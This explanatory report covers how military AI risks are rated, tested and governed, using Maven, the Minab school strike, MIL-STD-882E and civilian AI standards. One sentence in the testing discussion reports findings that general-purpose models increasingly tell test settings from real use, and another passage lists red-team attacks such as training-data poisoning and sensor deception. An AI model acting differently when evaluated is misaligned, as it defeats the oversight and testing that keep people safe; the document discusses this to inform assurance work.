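# Risk management standards and norms of use for military AI, and whether countries can share them

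## What military AI is, and how standards, norms and laws differ

Military AI is any AI system that armed forces use, from weapons and targeting software to logistics and office tools. Most recent systems rely on machine learning, in which engineers adjust a mathematical model until its outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than writing out every rule. Armed forces manage the risks of these systems with engineering standards, test procedures, approval rules, political declarations and contract terms. These instruments differ in who writes them, how precise they are and whether anyone can enforce them. Those differences largely determine whether a country can share its rules with an ally or a rival.

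### Three kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The Israeli Harpy is a long-serving example. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects signals from an enemy radar, then dives at the source without anyone approving that particular attack. Newer drones can instead use trained image recognition to find targets. Ukraine's army developed autonomous attack drones in 2024 because Russian jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and aircraft, and a drone that can finish the attack alone does not need the link. Attacking without further human action also makes these weapons dangerous. If the software mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, or if the radar stands beside a clinic, nobody may be able to stop the attack, and every drone with that software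 is liable to repeat the mistake.

A decision-support system recommends, ranks or summarises, but leaves the decision to a person. The best-documented one is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. Computer-vision software, which recognises objects in images, puts a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects it, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen.

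The gain in speed is large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS argues that this speed need not reduce analytical rigour. Two strikes give some reason to doubt this, although the public evidence does not clearly show that the software was to blame in either.

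The earlier one took place in 2019 in the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the attack killed two farm labourers on their way home and tore off the right arm of a third man. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Maven was correct that there was a vehicle. If the survivor's account is true, the error was made by the people who judged the vehicle to be hostile.

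On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead. American records still listed the building as a naval facility. An analyst had flagged the change of use in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. Maven's role in the strike is disputed. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people and outdated information. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry leaves the role of AI unresolved. Both accounts could be true, because software that uses an outdated entry can recommend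 the wrong building without malfunctioning, and a reviewer who sees the same entry has little reason to object.

A general-purpose language model is a program, trained on a vast body of text, that can draft, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject. The Pentagon's portal for such tools, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed at the end of August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The ChatGPT version, ChatGPT Mil, is for sensitive but unclassified staff work such as planning, logistics and paperwork. Officials told Nextgov that they did not want the portal's models used in combat (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Before a model is released, one agency builds a closed environment for it, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

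The likely failures here are more mundane and more widespread. A language model can invent a fact or omit an important paragraph, and the result will still read smoothly. J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen warned, in remarks carried by HODL FM, that people tend to give these models the benefit of the doubt. Branch also said that a closed military network does not solve the problem of secrecy, because most people on the network are not authorized to see most secrets. Some managers are pushing staff to use the tools more. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that nobody on their team may bring in a product without running it through AI at least once.

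The three kinds overlap in practice. Language models also run inside Maven, where they answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The Pentagon has since arranged to put more commercial models on classified networks that, according to DW, can hold information up to the secret level. The same model may therefore edit a supply report in one office and help build a target list in another, and an error would have very different consequences in each.

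### The life cycle, and why trained models are hard to assess

A fault can enter a military system at any point between the first idea and the scrapyard. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 lists the phases as pre-design, design, development, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, match existing military tools to this cycle. For a target-recognition program, it would run roughly as follows:

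- Before design, a review board asks whether software should do the job at all.
- During development, engineers choose and document the training images.
- Testers check the program against its specification and against its real task. The usual abbreviation for this work is TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation.
- The buyer writes requirements for safety and transparency into the contract.
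- Once the program is in service, operating procedures govern its use, and after-action reviews collect its errors.
- At the end, somebody has to withdraw it, along with whatever other systems have come to depend on it.

Real programmes do not always follow this order. Maven's algorithms reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, by Shabibi's account. In March 2026 a Pentagon memo set out to make Maven a "program of record", an approved programme with its own stable funding. By then every American regional command used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The longer version of the story on ArcaMax adds that the new status was meant to enable rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. The Pentagon was therefore still promising these arrangements more than eight years after Maven's first use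 in a war zone, though this does not rule out earlier testing.

Trained models are also harder to test than ordinary software. An ordinary fire-control program computes the path of a shell from range, wind and charge. Engineers wrote the formula, so a reviewer can read it, trace a wrong answer to a line of code and correct that line. A model trained to recognise tanks has no line of code that defines a tank. Its behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights set during training, few of which mean anything to a reader. Testers mostly have to show it images and count the errors, which gives an error rate for images like the ones they used.

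That error rate also applies to only one version of the model. Retraining on new data can improve a model at one task and make it worse at another without anyone noticing, and a replacement model may fail in different ways. Anthropic's Claude still supplied Maven's language functions during the war with Iran. After a contract dispute in early 2026, however, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent and other reporters that all of Maven's work had moved to other companies' models months earlier. He said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. Users notice speed and convenience immediately, but only new tests can show whether the new models make different mistakes on the same tasks.

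Military AI can also face conditions in war that it did not face in training or testing. Shabibi reports that developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Footage from one country contains few examples of another country's terrain, weather or vehicles, and performance on unfamiliar scenes may drop without any warning on the screen. Civilian AI also meets unfamiliar conditions, mostly by accident, but an enemy will create them deliberately with camouflage, decoys and jamming.

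### One rule in five forms

Suppose that a government wants a human to approve each strike. It can put that rule into several kinds of text:

- A technical standard sets out how to build, assess or test something, precisely enough that an inspector can check compliance.
- An internal policy is an instruction from a government to its own forces and officials.
- A norm of use is a shared expectation about what military AI may do and under what human control. It can rest on common practice alone or take written form.
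- A political declaration is a public text that governments endorse without accepting legal duties.
- A treaty is a written agreement that binds, under international law, the states that join it.

The wordings in this table are invented for illustration.

| Form | How it might state the rule | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | "The weapon shall not release until an authenticated operator confirms the displayed target. In 10,000 simulated attempts without confirmation, no release shall occur." | The buyer, who can refuse delivery, or a test authority, which can withhold certification |
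| Internal policy | "No unit shall carry out a strike unless an authorised officer has approved the target." | Commanders, inspectors and military courts, unless the ministry grants a waiver |
| Norm of use | "Responsible armed forces keep a human decision behind every strike." | Nobody formally. Other states and the public can criticise, or refuse to cooperate |
| Political declaration | "Endorsing states should ensure human approval of each strike." | No court. Other endorsing states can ask questions and apply pressure |
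| Treaty | "Each State Party undertakes never to carry out a strike without human approval." | Other parties, through the treaty's own procedures or an international court with jurisdiction, and national courts where domestic law allows |

All of these forms exist for military AI. Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, is an internal policy. The REAIM summits on responsible military AI produce declarations, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, is a treaty whose members discuss autonomous weapons. About 60 states have endorsed a Political Declaration that the United States sponsored in 2023, according to *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025).

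A standard is voluntary until a policy or contract makes it compulsory. Persi Paoli and Afina regard procurement as a form of "soft law" because a developer who ignores the military's specifications does not get the contract. A treaty has legal force from the start but tends to leave the detail open. The treaty wording in the table, for example, does not settle whether an officer may approve fifty targets with one click.

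Liivoja's comparison of existing texts contains a real example of the same gap. The declaration from the 2024 REAIM summit calls for AI applications to be "human-centric" but does not explain the term. The British defence ministry's policy on the same principle requires staff to identify every group of people whom a system affects, including the targets of an attack, and assess the effect on them. An auditor could check whether staff had done that, but not whether a system met the summit's undefined standard.

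The detail matters because a broad rule can be easy to satisfy. At Barisha, a commander called in the attack. EconoTimes reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human also made the final decision at Minab. If so, both strikes complied with the broad rule. A more exact version, such as one specifying how recent the information on a target must be, would have been more likely to stop the attack on the school.

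### The law that already applies

No state needs a new treaty for the law of war to cover AI. International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict whatever the technology, and it places three main demands on an attacker:

- **Distinction:** attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects as such.
- **Proportionality:** do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
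- **Precautions:** take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

These duties fall on states and people, and cannot be transferred to software. Engineering tests are also more relevant to some of the duties than to others. An error rate for telling tanks from buses is relevant to distinction, but proportionality requires a judgement about a particular attack at a particular moment, which no test score can supply. Precautions concern the whole process around the software, including the age of its data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions. On that reading, the legal fault does not depend on whether Maven proposed the school.

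Liivoja reads the declarations' promises of lawfulness to mean that obeying the law is necessary for responsible use but not sufficient. Some of the declarations' other principles help to interpret existing law, and some go beyond it.

### Three meanings of "sharing"

Governments and researchers use "sharing" for three different acts. One is publishing a standard so that anyone can read it, as the Pentagon does with MIL-STD-882E, its standard practice for system safety. This carries little risk when the text describes a method, and more when it reveals what a weapon cannot do. For military doctrine, Persi Paoli and Afina suggest, as a compromise, that a state keep the full text secret and release a short unclassified summary. Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to adopt it.

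Recognising an ally's standard goes further, because it means accepting the ally's test results in place of one's own. If Canada recognised Norway's standard for target-recognition software, it could field a Norwegian system without repeating the tests. Canada would then bear the risk that Norway had missed something, and would want to see test data that may be secret or belong to a company. NATO allies already use Maven, but using the same product does not commit them to agree on which tests it must pass. Persi Paoli and Afina observe that states align their internal rules only as far as this gives them a military advantage, for example within an alliance.

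Sharing can also mean giving a rival safety knowledge, such as how to detect faulty sensors or build a lock that prevents unauthorised launch. A country has a selfish reason to do this, because a rival's malfunctioning weapon could start a war that neither side wants. But making a rival's weapon more reliable also makes it more useful, and explaining how a system fails can show an enemy how to make it fail. Neither side has to adopt the other's standards or trust the other's tests to share this knowledge.

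## Scoring hazards: system safety standards applied to AI

MIL-STD-882E is the US military's general method for finding the ways a system could cause accidental harm, reducing the danger, and deciding who may accept the remaining risk. Engineers apply it to explosives, vehicles and software. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, Pentagon engineering officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) list it beside Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous weapons to have appropriate system safety.

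The Pentagon issued MIL-STD-882E in May 2012, a few months before neural networks began to dominate image recognition. In 2021 it chartered a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a civilian one. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical team had found 62 gaps, and that a new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a higher council agreed. The current version appears to be 882E with Change 1, a September 2023 amendment. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E CHANGE 1* (2023), lists it as the latest, and a May 2026 safety supplement from the Department of the Air Force, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still refers to 882E.

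### From a list of hazards to a signature

Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a team begins by listing hazards. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event that unintentionally kills or injures people or damages property or the environment. If recognition software can confuse a bus with an armoured vehicle, that is a hazard, and a resulting strike on a bus would be a mishap. The team looks for hazards in the hardware, the software, how people operate the system and where they will use it. It records each hazard in a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can read.

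The word "unintentionally" makes it unclear whether some errors involving targeting software count as mishaps. At Minab the crew meant to hit the building but was wrong about what it was, so someone reading the word narrowly could call the strike an intelligence failure rather than a mishap. Change 1 partly closes this gap. According to DeLuca and Vega, the amendment defines civilian harm and requires a programme to identify measures against it and write them into its specifications.

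The team next rates how bad each mishap could be. "Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers a permanent partial disability, three people in hospital or a loss of at least $1 million, and "marginal" and "negligible" cover lesser harm. Because one death is enough for the top category, Barisha, with two reported deaths, and Minab, with 157, would both be rated catastrophic.

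The next step is to estimate probability, preferably from real frequency data, though the standard allows a verbal judgement where none exist. The percentages below come from an optional appendix, and the risk levels from the mandatory matrix.

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
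| Probable (1% to under 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to under 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to under 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone never scores below Medium unless the designers remove it altogether, in which case it leaves the matrix.

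Other organisations use similar words for very different numbers. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) compares the military scale with one from NASA, where "likely" begins at 40% and "near certainty" at 80%. A 2% chance is "probable" on the American military's example scale but far below "likely" on NASA's, so two allies who exchanged only the labels could badly misunderstand each other.

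The team must then reduce the risk, and the standard ranks the ways of doing so from most to least effective. For the munition that confuses buses with armoured vehicles, they might look like this:

1. Remove the hazard by choosing another design, such as a weapon that a person aims.
2. Change the design to make the mishap rarer or less severe, for example by adding a second type of sensor.
3. Add a safety device, such as a lock that prevents attacks outside a set area.
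4. Add a warning that alerts the operator when the image is unclear.
5. Rely on procedures and training, such as teaching operators to check every target.

Human approval of targets, which features heavily in political declarations, does not fit neatly into this order. Engineers can build a safety device that stops the weapon from firing until someone presses a button, but whether that person checks the target properly first depends mostly on training, which ranks last. The standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone where a mishap could be catastrophic or critical.

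Finally, somebody has to accept the remaining risk. The Department of Defense's engineering instruction *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) assigns High risks to the acquisition chief of the service concerned, Serious risks to an official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and the rest to the programme's manager. A representative of the users must also agree to any High or Serious risk, but civilians near the target have no such representative.

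The matrix does not prohibit any weapon. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official is "willing to accept without additional mitigation", so a High rating moves the decision to a more senior official and leaves a record of who made it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) attributes this to the needs of combat, where commanders may reasonably accept an unreduced risk to get an urgently needed capability. That is a fair reason to accept risk to the soldiers who need the weapon, but a weaker one for accepting risk to people who gain nothing from it.

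After a risk is accepted, the programme office has to watch for changes in the software, the users and the mission, and obtain a new signature if the risk turns out to be higher than it thought. For a system under this standard, replacing one language model with another, as happened in Maven, would be such a change.

### How much checking the software needs

Engineers can measure how fast a metal part wears out by studying many similar parts. Software instead fails when its design handles a situation wrongly, and it will fail every time that situation recurs. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) calls such failures systematic rather than random, and argues that methods built around random breakdowns miss the underlying design faults. The 2012 standard already reflects part of this argument, since it describes the failure probability of a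 single software function as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out estimating it from historical data.

It has the team first assess how much authority the software has over dangerous hardware and how severe a mishap could be, leaving probability for later. Together these give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum amount of analysis and testing. The table shows the result for software that could contribute to a death.

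| Degree of control | Meaning, in brief | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | No safe way to detect a fault and step in | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | Independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the command, with several independent safeguards | 2 | The same, without the code analysis |
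| Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| No safety impact | No control and no safety information | 5 | None |

If a programme's tasks for index 1 are missing or incomplete, the team must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager can then pay to complete the tasks or ask for formal acceptance of the High risk.

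A munition that attacks without further human action belongs in the top row. A tool that proposes targets is harder to place. The standard puts software that produces information for critical decisions in the third row, but only if the system has several independent safeguards for each danger. One officer looking at a screen does not meet that condition. A programme could still cite that officer to claim a lower index, which would reduce the required analysis, and then count the officer again when estimating how many errors get through. Neither use is justified if the officer rarely disagrees with the tool.

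The listed work also suits ordinary software better than trained models. A code review, for example, reveals little about a model whose behaviour depends on its weights. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a talk from the US Army's aviation and missile safety office, argues that risk assessment techniques and criteria need adapting for AI. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, sets out a Navy engineer's proposal for 14 AI-specific tasks across five stages. Such tasks would give reviewers something relevant to inspect, but would not by themselves supply an error rate.

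### A munition on the matrix

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reusable munition misidentifies its target in 1 of 1,000 engagements and is used in 20 engagements over its life. If the engagements are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. If a person checks each target and catches a share *c* of the errors, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − 0.001 × (1 − *c*))²⁰.

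A wrong attack could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic throughout. The last column gives the expected number of wrong attacks from a fleet of 1,000 munitions.

| Human check | Lifetime chance of a wrong attack | Probability level | Risk level | Wrong attacks, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | Probable | High | 20 |
| Catches 40%, because operators trust the machine | 1.2% | Probable | High | 12 |
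| Catches 90% | 0.2% | Occasional | High | 2 |
| Catches 95% | Just under 0.1% | Remote | Serious | 1 |

The matrix is coarse. A check that catches 90% of errors cuts wrong attacks tenfold but leaves the rating at High. Going from 90% to 95% prevents only one more wrong attack across the whole fleet, yet it lowers the rating and lets a less senior official sign. The result at 95% is 0.09995%, just below the threshold, so a programme short of time would have an incentive to estimate 95% rather than 94%. To bring the rating down to Medium, the check would have to miss fewer than one error in 20,000. No plausible amount of operator training would achieve that, which makes the standard's preference for changing the design look sensible.

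The unit of counting matters just as much. The standard's appendix lets a programme measure probability per item, per missile firing, per flight hour or in other ways. Measured per engagement, the poor check that catches only 40% of errors leaves an error rate of 0.06%. That probability counts as Remote, which lowers the risk rating to Serious, so only the less senior signature is required even though the weapon and its operators haven't changed. Anyone who reads another country's risk rating would need to know which unit it used.

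### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Trained models tend to fail on particular kinds of scene, rather than at random as the example assumed. Suppose the munition gets 1 in 10 engagements wrong over snow-covered villages and almost none wrong elsewhere, and that such villages made up 1 in 100 of the test scenes. The average is still 1 in 1,000. But a unit that fights only in snow-covered villages has an 88% chance of at least one wrong attack over the munition's 20 engagements, so the test average, though accurate, would be nearly useless to that unit.

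The human check may fail along with the machine, because a blurred image is hard for both and an outdated database misleads both. The 90% in the example would have to come from trials with the errors the software actually makes and the time pressure operators actually face, since errors planted for an exercise could be much easier to spot.

Often nobody knows the 1 in 1,000 figure. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) cites the civil aviation software standard DO-178C, which warns, much as the military standard does, that engineers cannot quantify software errors the way they quantify random hardware failures. Showing that a failure probability is small takes a great many tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that general-purpose models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. A model's test record might then say little about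 how it behaves in the field.

An appendix to MIL-STD-882E offers a way to score software faults without probabilities. The team counts the independent barriers that would still prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap after the software fails. The risk is High with no barriers, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. This avoids inventing a number, but it ignores how well each barrier works, so a person who catches 40% of errors counts as much as one who catches 90%.

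The method works worst when an enemy causes errors on purpose, because the probability of an error then depends partly on the enemy's effort. If an enemy discovers a painted pattern that makes the software classify a bus as a tank, they can use it every day until the software changes, and an error rate measured before the discovery doesn't predict the rate after it. Khlaaf follows the usual professional distinction, in which safety engineers protect the surroundings from the system and security engineers protect the system from hostile surroundings.

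*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a military robot could pass both its security and safety reviews and still be dangerous. The security testers look for familiar flaws in the application, and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable, but neither group tries a doctored image that would make the robot move unsafely.

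The standard is still useful. It requires a team to write down its hazards, prefer design changes over warnings, and put a name to each decision. Khlaaf recommends it as a foundation for AI risk assessment, with the large addition of an "operational design domain", which describes the exact conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For the munition, these could be daylight, open country and no snow. The 1 in 1,000 figure would then apply only within those limits, and a commander in a snow-covered village would know that nobody had shown the weapon to be safe there.

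The remedy works less well for general-purpose models. Khlaaf considers that their risks cannot feasibly be evaluated without defined limits, because the models have so many possible uses. A programme could still assess one of these models for a single use, but the assessment would not carry over to other uses.

### What the civilian standards add

The three civilian documents most often mentioned as alternatives all cover how an organisation manages AI risk, and none contains anything like the matrix above.

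The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. Under its four headings, an organisation should assign responsibilities ("govern"), establish what the system is for and whom it could affect ("map"), test and track the risks ("measure"), and decide what to do about them ("manage"). The framework covers harms that the military standard largely omits, such as unfair treatment and loss of privacy. Each organisation decides how much risk is too much, and the framework does not specify which official must sign off on the risk.

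ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, adapts the general risk-management standard ISO 31000 to AI. It gives guidance on identifying, analysing and treating risks throughout a system's life, but it too sets no threshold. It also describes sources of risk specific to AI, such as poor training data.

An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001. The organisation must have an AI policy, clear roles, a procedure for assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits and a way to correct faults. The certificate covers the management system, not the product, so a supplier could hold a valid certificate and still sell a target recogniser that is wrong in 1 of 100 engagements. Khlaaf warns that people often confuse such management frameworks with risk assessments.

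Armed forces borrow from this literature. Kapusta and colleagues, several of them from the Pentagon's AI office, took their definition of an AI system from NIST and their definition of risk from MIL-STD-882E, and also drew on ISO 31000. Their framework requires a programme to argue, with evidence, that its system will achieve its purpose within a defined scope "without introducing unacceptable risks", and to keep that argument up to date after fielding. A single argument can therefore combine test results, security findings and legal reviews. The framework leaves the choice of risk-assessment technique to the developer, so two programmes could both follow it and still produce ratings that nobody can compare.

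The larger omission is that civilian standards don't account for the purpose of a weapon. They treat harm to people as something to avoid, whereas a weapon that works as intended does harm, so the question is whom it harms. Khlaaf makes a related point about AI safety generally, that a system can meet its specification without being safe. A munition that reliably finds and destroys radars meets its specification even when the radar stands beside a clinic. Somebody has to write a separate safety requirement about the clinic, and the civilian standards offer no help in deciding how many civilian casualties are too many, which is a question for the law of war.

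### The military gap in European law, and attempts to fill it

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns many civilian expectations into law. It requires risk management, good data, technical documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems. The Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The preamble justifies this exclusion mainly on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

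The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same image-analysis product to border police and to an army, it must meet the Act's requirements for the civilian sale, though the army may still use the product for military purposes outside the Act. A military system comes under the Act once it is used for police work. A European army may therefore benefit indirectly from civilian rules when it buys a commercial product, but not when it orders a targeting system built only for war, where mistakes are likely to kill the most people.

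Several bodies have proposed guidance to address this gap. In 2025, the European Defence Agency, which helps EU members cooperate on military equipment, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence. It covers existing standards, testing and certification, and human factors. Its advice to governments and industry is not binding.

In 2024, a research group at the Standards Association of IEEE, a large engineering society, proposed a nine-stage life cycle for military AI that marks the points where people can make decisions. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) builds on this life cycle with advice from 49 specialists. Its definition of human agency is more exact than most, requiring that a person be able to understand and reasonably foresee what the system will do, decide in time, and act in a way that affects its use. An operator who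 approves targets too quickly to examine them would not meet that definition, even though a human formally approved every strike. The definition does not include a way to measure how far short the operator falls.

That measurement would help most with the munition example, where the outcome depended heavily on the human check. *Human-AI Systems Test & Evaluation (HAISTE)*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, proposes an American national standard for testing AI together with its users in realistic conditions. From such a common test, a buyer could learn whether operators catch 90% of a system's errors or 40%.

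Military standards can also borrow from industry. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the military standard for giving little detail on which safeguards suit which level of risk, and uses the safety standard for road vehicles to supply it. Civilian bodies can write standards for defence directly, too. ISO (2025) lists one, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7, which covers systems engineering on defence programmes. It is not specific to AI, but it shows that an international committee can agree on defence engineering when the subject is method rather than the performance of a particular weapon.

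Better data on failures may matter more than another framework. A draft from a House Armed Services subcommittee would create a channel for Pentagon staff and contractors to report AI incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. It would cover cases where a system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably do so, operates outside its approved limits, or degrades materially in performance. Near misses would count, and they are usually far more common than disasters. After some years of such reports, a team that estimates a hazard's probability at 1 in 1,000 might have data to support the number, at least for errors that somebody noticed.

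## Testing military AI and what the results can prove

A risk matrix needs a failure probability, and for a new system most of the evidence for it has to come from tests. The Pentagon has published a detailed procedure for testing military AI. Following it can uncover many faults, but showing that dangerous errors are very rare takes more trials than most programmes could run, and the results apply only to the version and conditions tested.

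### Which testing rules are in force

Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what a programme must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The main binding text on AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It covers operational testing, in which typical users try a system in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines how well a weapon destroys its target and survives attack.

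The manual appears to remain in force. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still listed it in July 2026 on the page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, and Courtney, a Navy officer, treats it as current in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026).

Two Department of Defense guidebooks advise on the earlier tests done during development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* came out in February 2025, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* followed in September. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which runs to at least April 2026, still lists the February guidebook.

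None of these documents gives a full procedure for testing a language model that helps to draft a target list. The manual excludes generative AI, the category that includes language models, until testing methods mature. The February guidebook leaves the special problems of generative AI to later editions, and the September one excludes decision aids that do not physically act. Congress has ordered a broader framework in section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, which requires a Pentagon team to develop standards for assessing AI models across the department, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Courtney gives June 2026 as the deadline for setting up the team.

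### From requirement to retest

Testers can only check what the requirements specify. A requirement that a system "reliably recognises tanks" can't be tested unless it also states the acceptable error rate, the distance, the light and the terrain. The September guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, subjective or untestable, and recommends involving the test team while officials are still writing them.

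The team then assembles its data, which the manual divides into four sets. Developers use training data to teach the model and validation data to tune it. They share a third set with the testers, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth set to themselves. This set must not repeat any example from the others and must include unfamiliar conditions as well as typical scenes.

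The measures the manual requires include precision and recall. Suppose a program labels 100 vehicles as tanks and 90 of them really are tanks. Its precision is 90%. If the images contained 120 tanks, its recall is 75%, because it found 90 of them. Troops are in danger when recall is poor, because the missed tanks can attack them, and poor precision endangers civilians. Precision also depends on the mix of vehicles. If civilian vehicles are ten times as common in the field as in the test, the same program will raise 100 false alarms instead of 10, and its precision will fall to 47%.

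The next step is simulation, for which the September guidebook describes software that can run trillions of scenarios faster than real time. Testers then run the AI on the system's actual processor to check whether it makes decisions quickly enough.

The system then moves outdoors for live trials, at first on a closed track where the testers control every target and obstacle. Later they test it in exercises with the people who will use it. The manual requires testers to check whether operators can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. These trials give the most direct evidence of how often a person catches the machine's errors, the factor that largely determined the munition's risk rating in the previous section.

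A red team, whose members play the enemy, also attacks the system. The manual's list of attacks includes corrupting the training data, deceiving the sensors, and questioning the model repeatedly to learn how it works. Ordinary network attacks matter too, and a separate manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), has governed cyber tests during development since February 2026. (The Pentagon has called itself the Department of War since 2025.)

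The test team combines its evidence into an argument that the system is safe and effective enough for a stated use, and an official then decides whether to certify the system. The September guidebook accepts weaker evidence if the system has a validated runtime monitor, a separate program that can block an unsafe action. That is reasonable when a simple rule defines the unsafe action, such as leaving a set area. A monitor helps less when the danger is that the system will mistake a bus for a tank, because the monitor would also have to recognise the bus.

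Once the system is in service, its operators need to know when conditions no longer match those in the tests. The manual calls for timely detection of such drift, and for ways to switch the system off or return to an earlier version. The programme manager must also decide in advance which changes will trigger a retest. The manual's main examples are new sensors, new data and new threats.

In practice these steps overlap and repeat, and none of them determines how many trials are enough. Courtney reports that each American service sets its own rules on sample sizes, statistical methods and attack scenarios. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force model that monitors aircraft engines for use on ship turbines, its testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results. Allies who hope to rely on each other's tests would find this harder because they have no common defence ministry.

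### What a clean run of trials shows

Suppose that a system fails in a proportion *p* of trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how high *p* could be while still giving a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, meaning that any system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test series. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the system is at least this safe.

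| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

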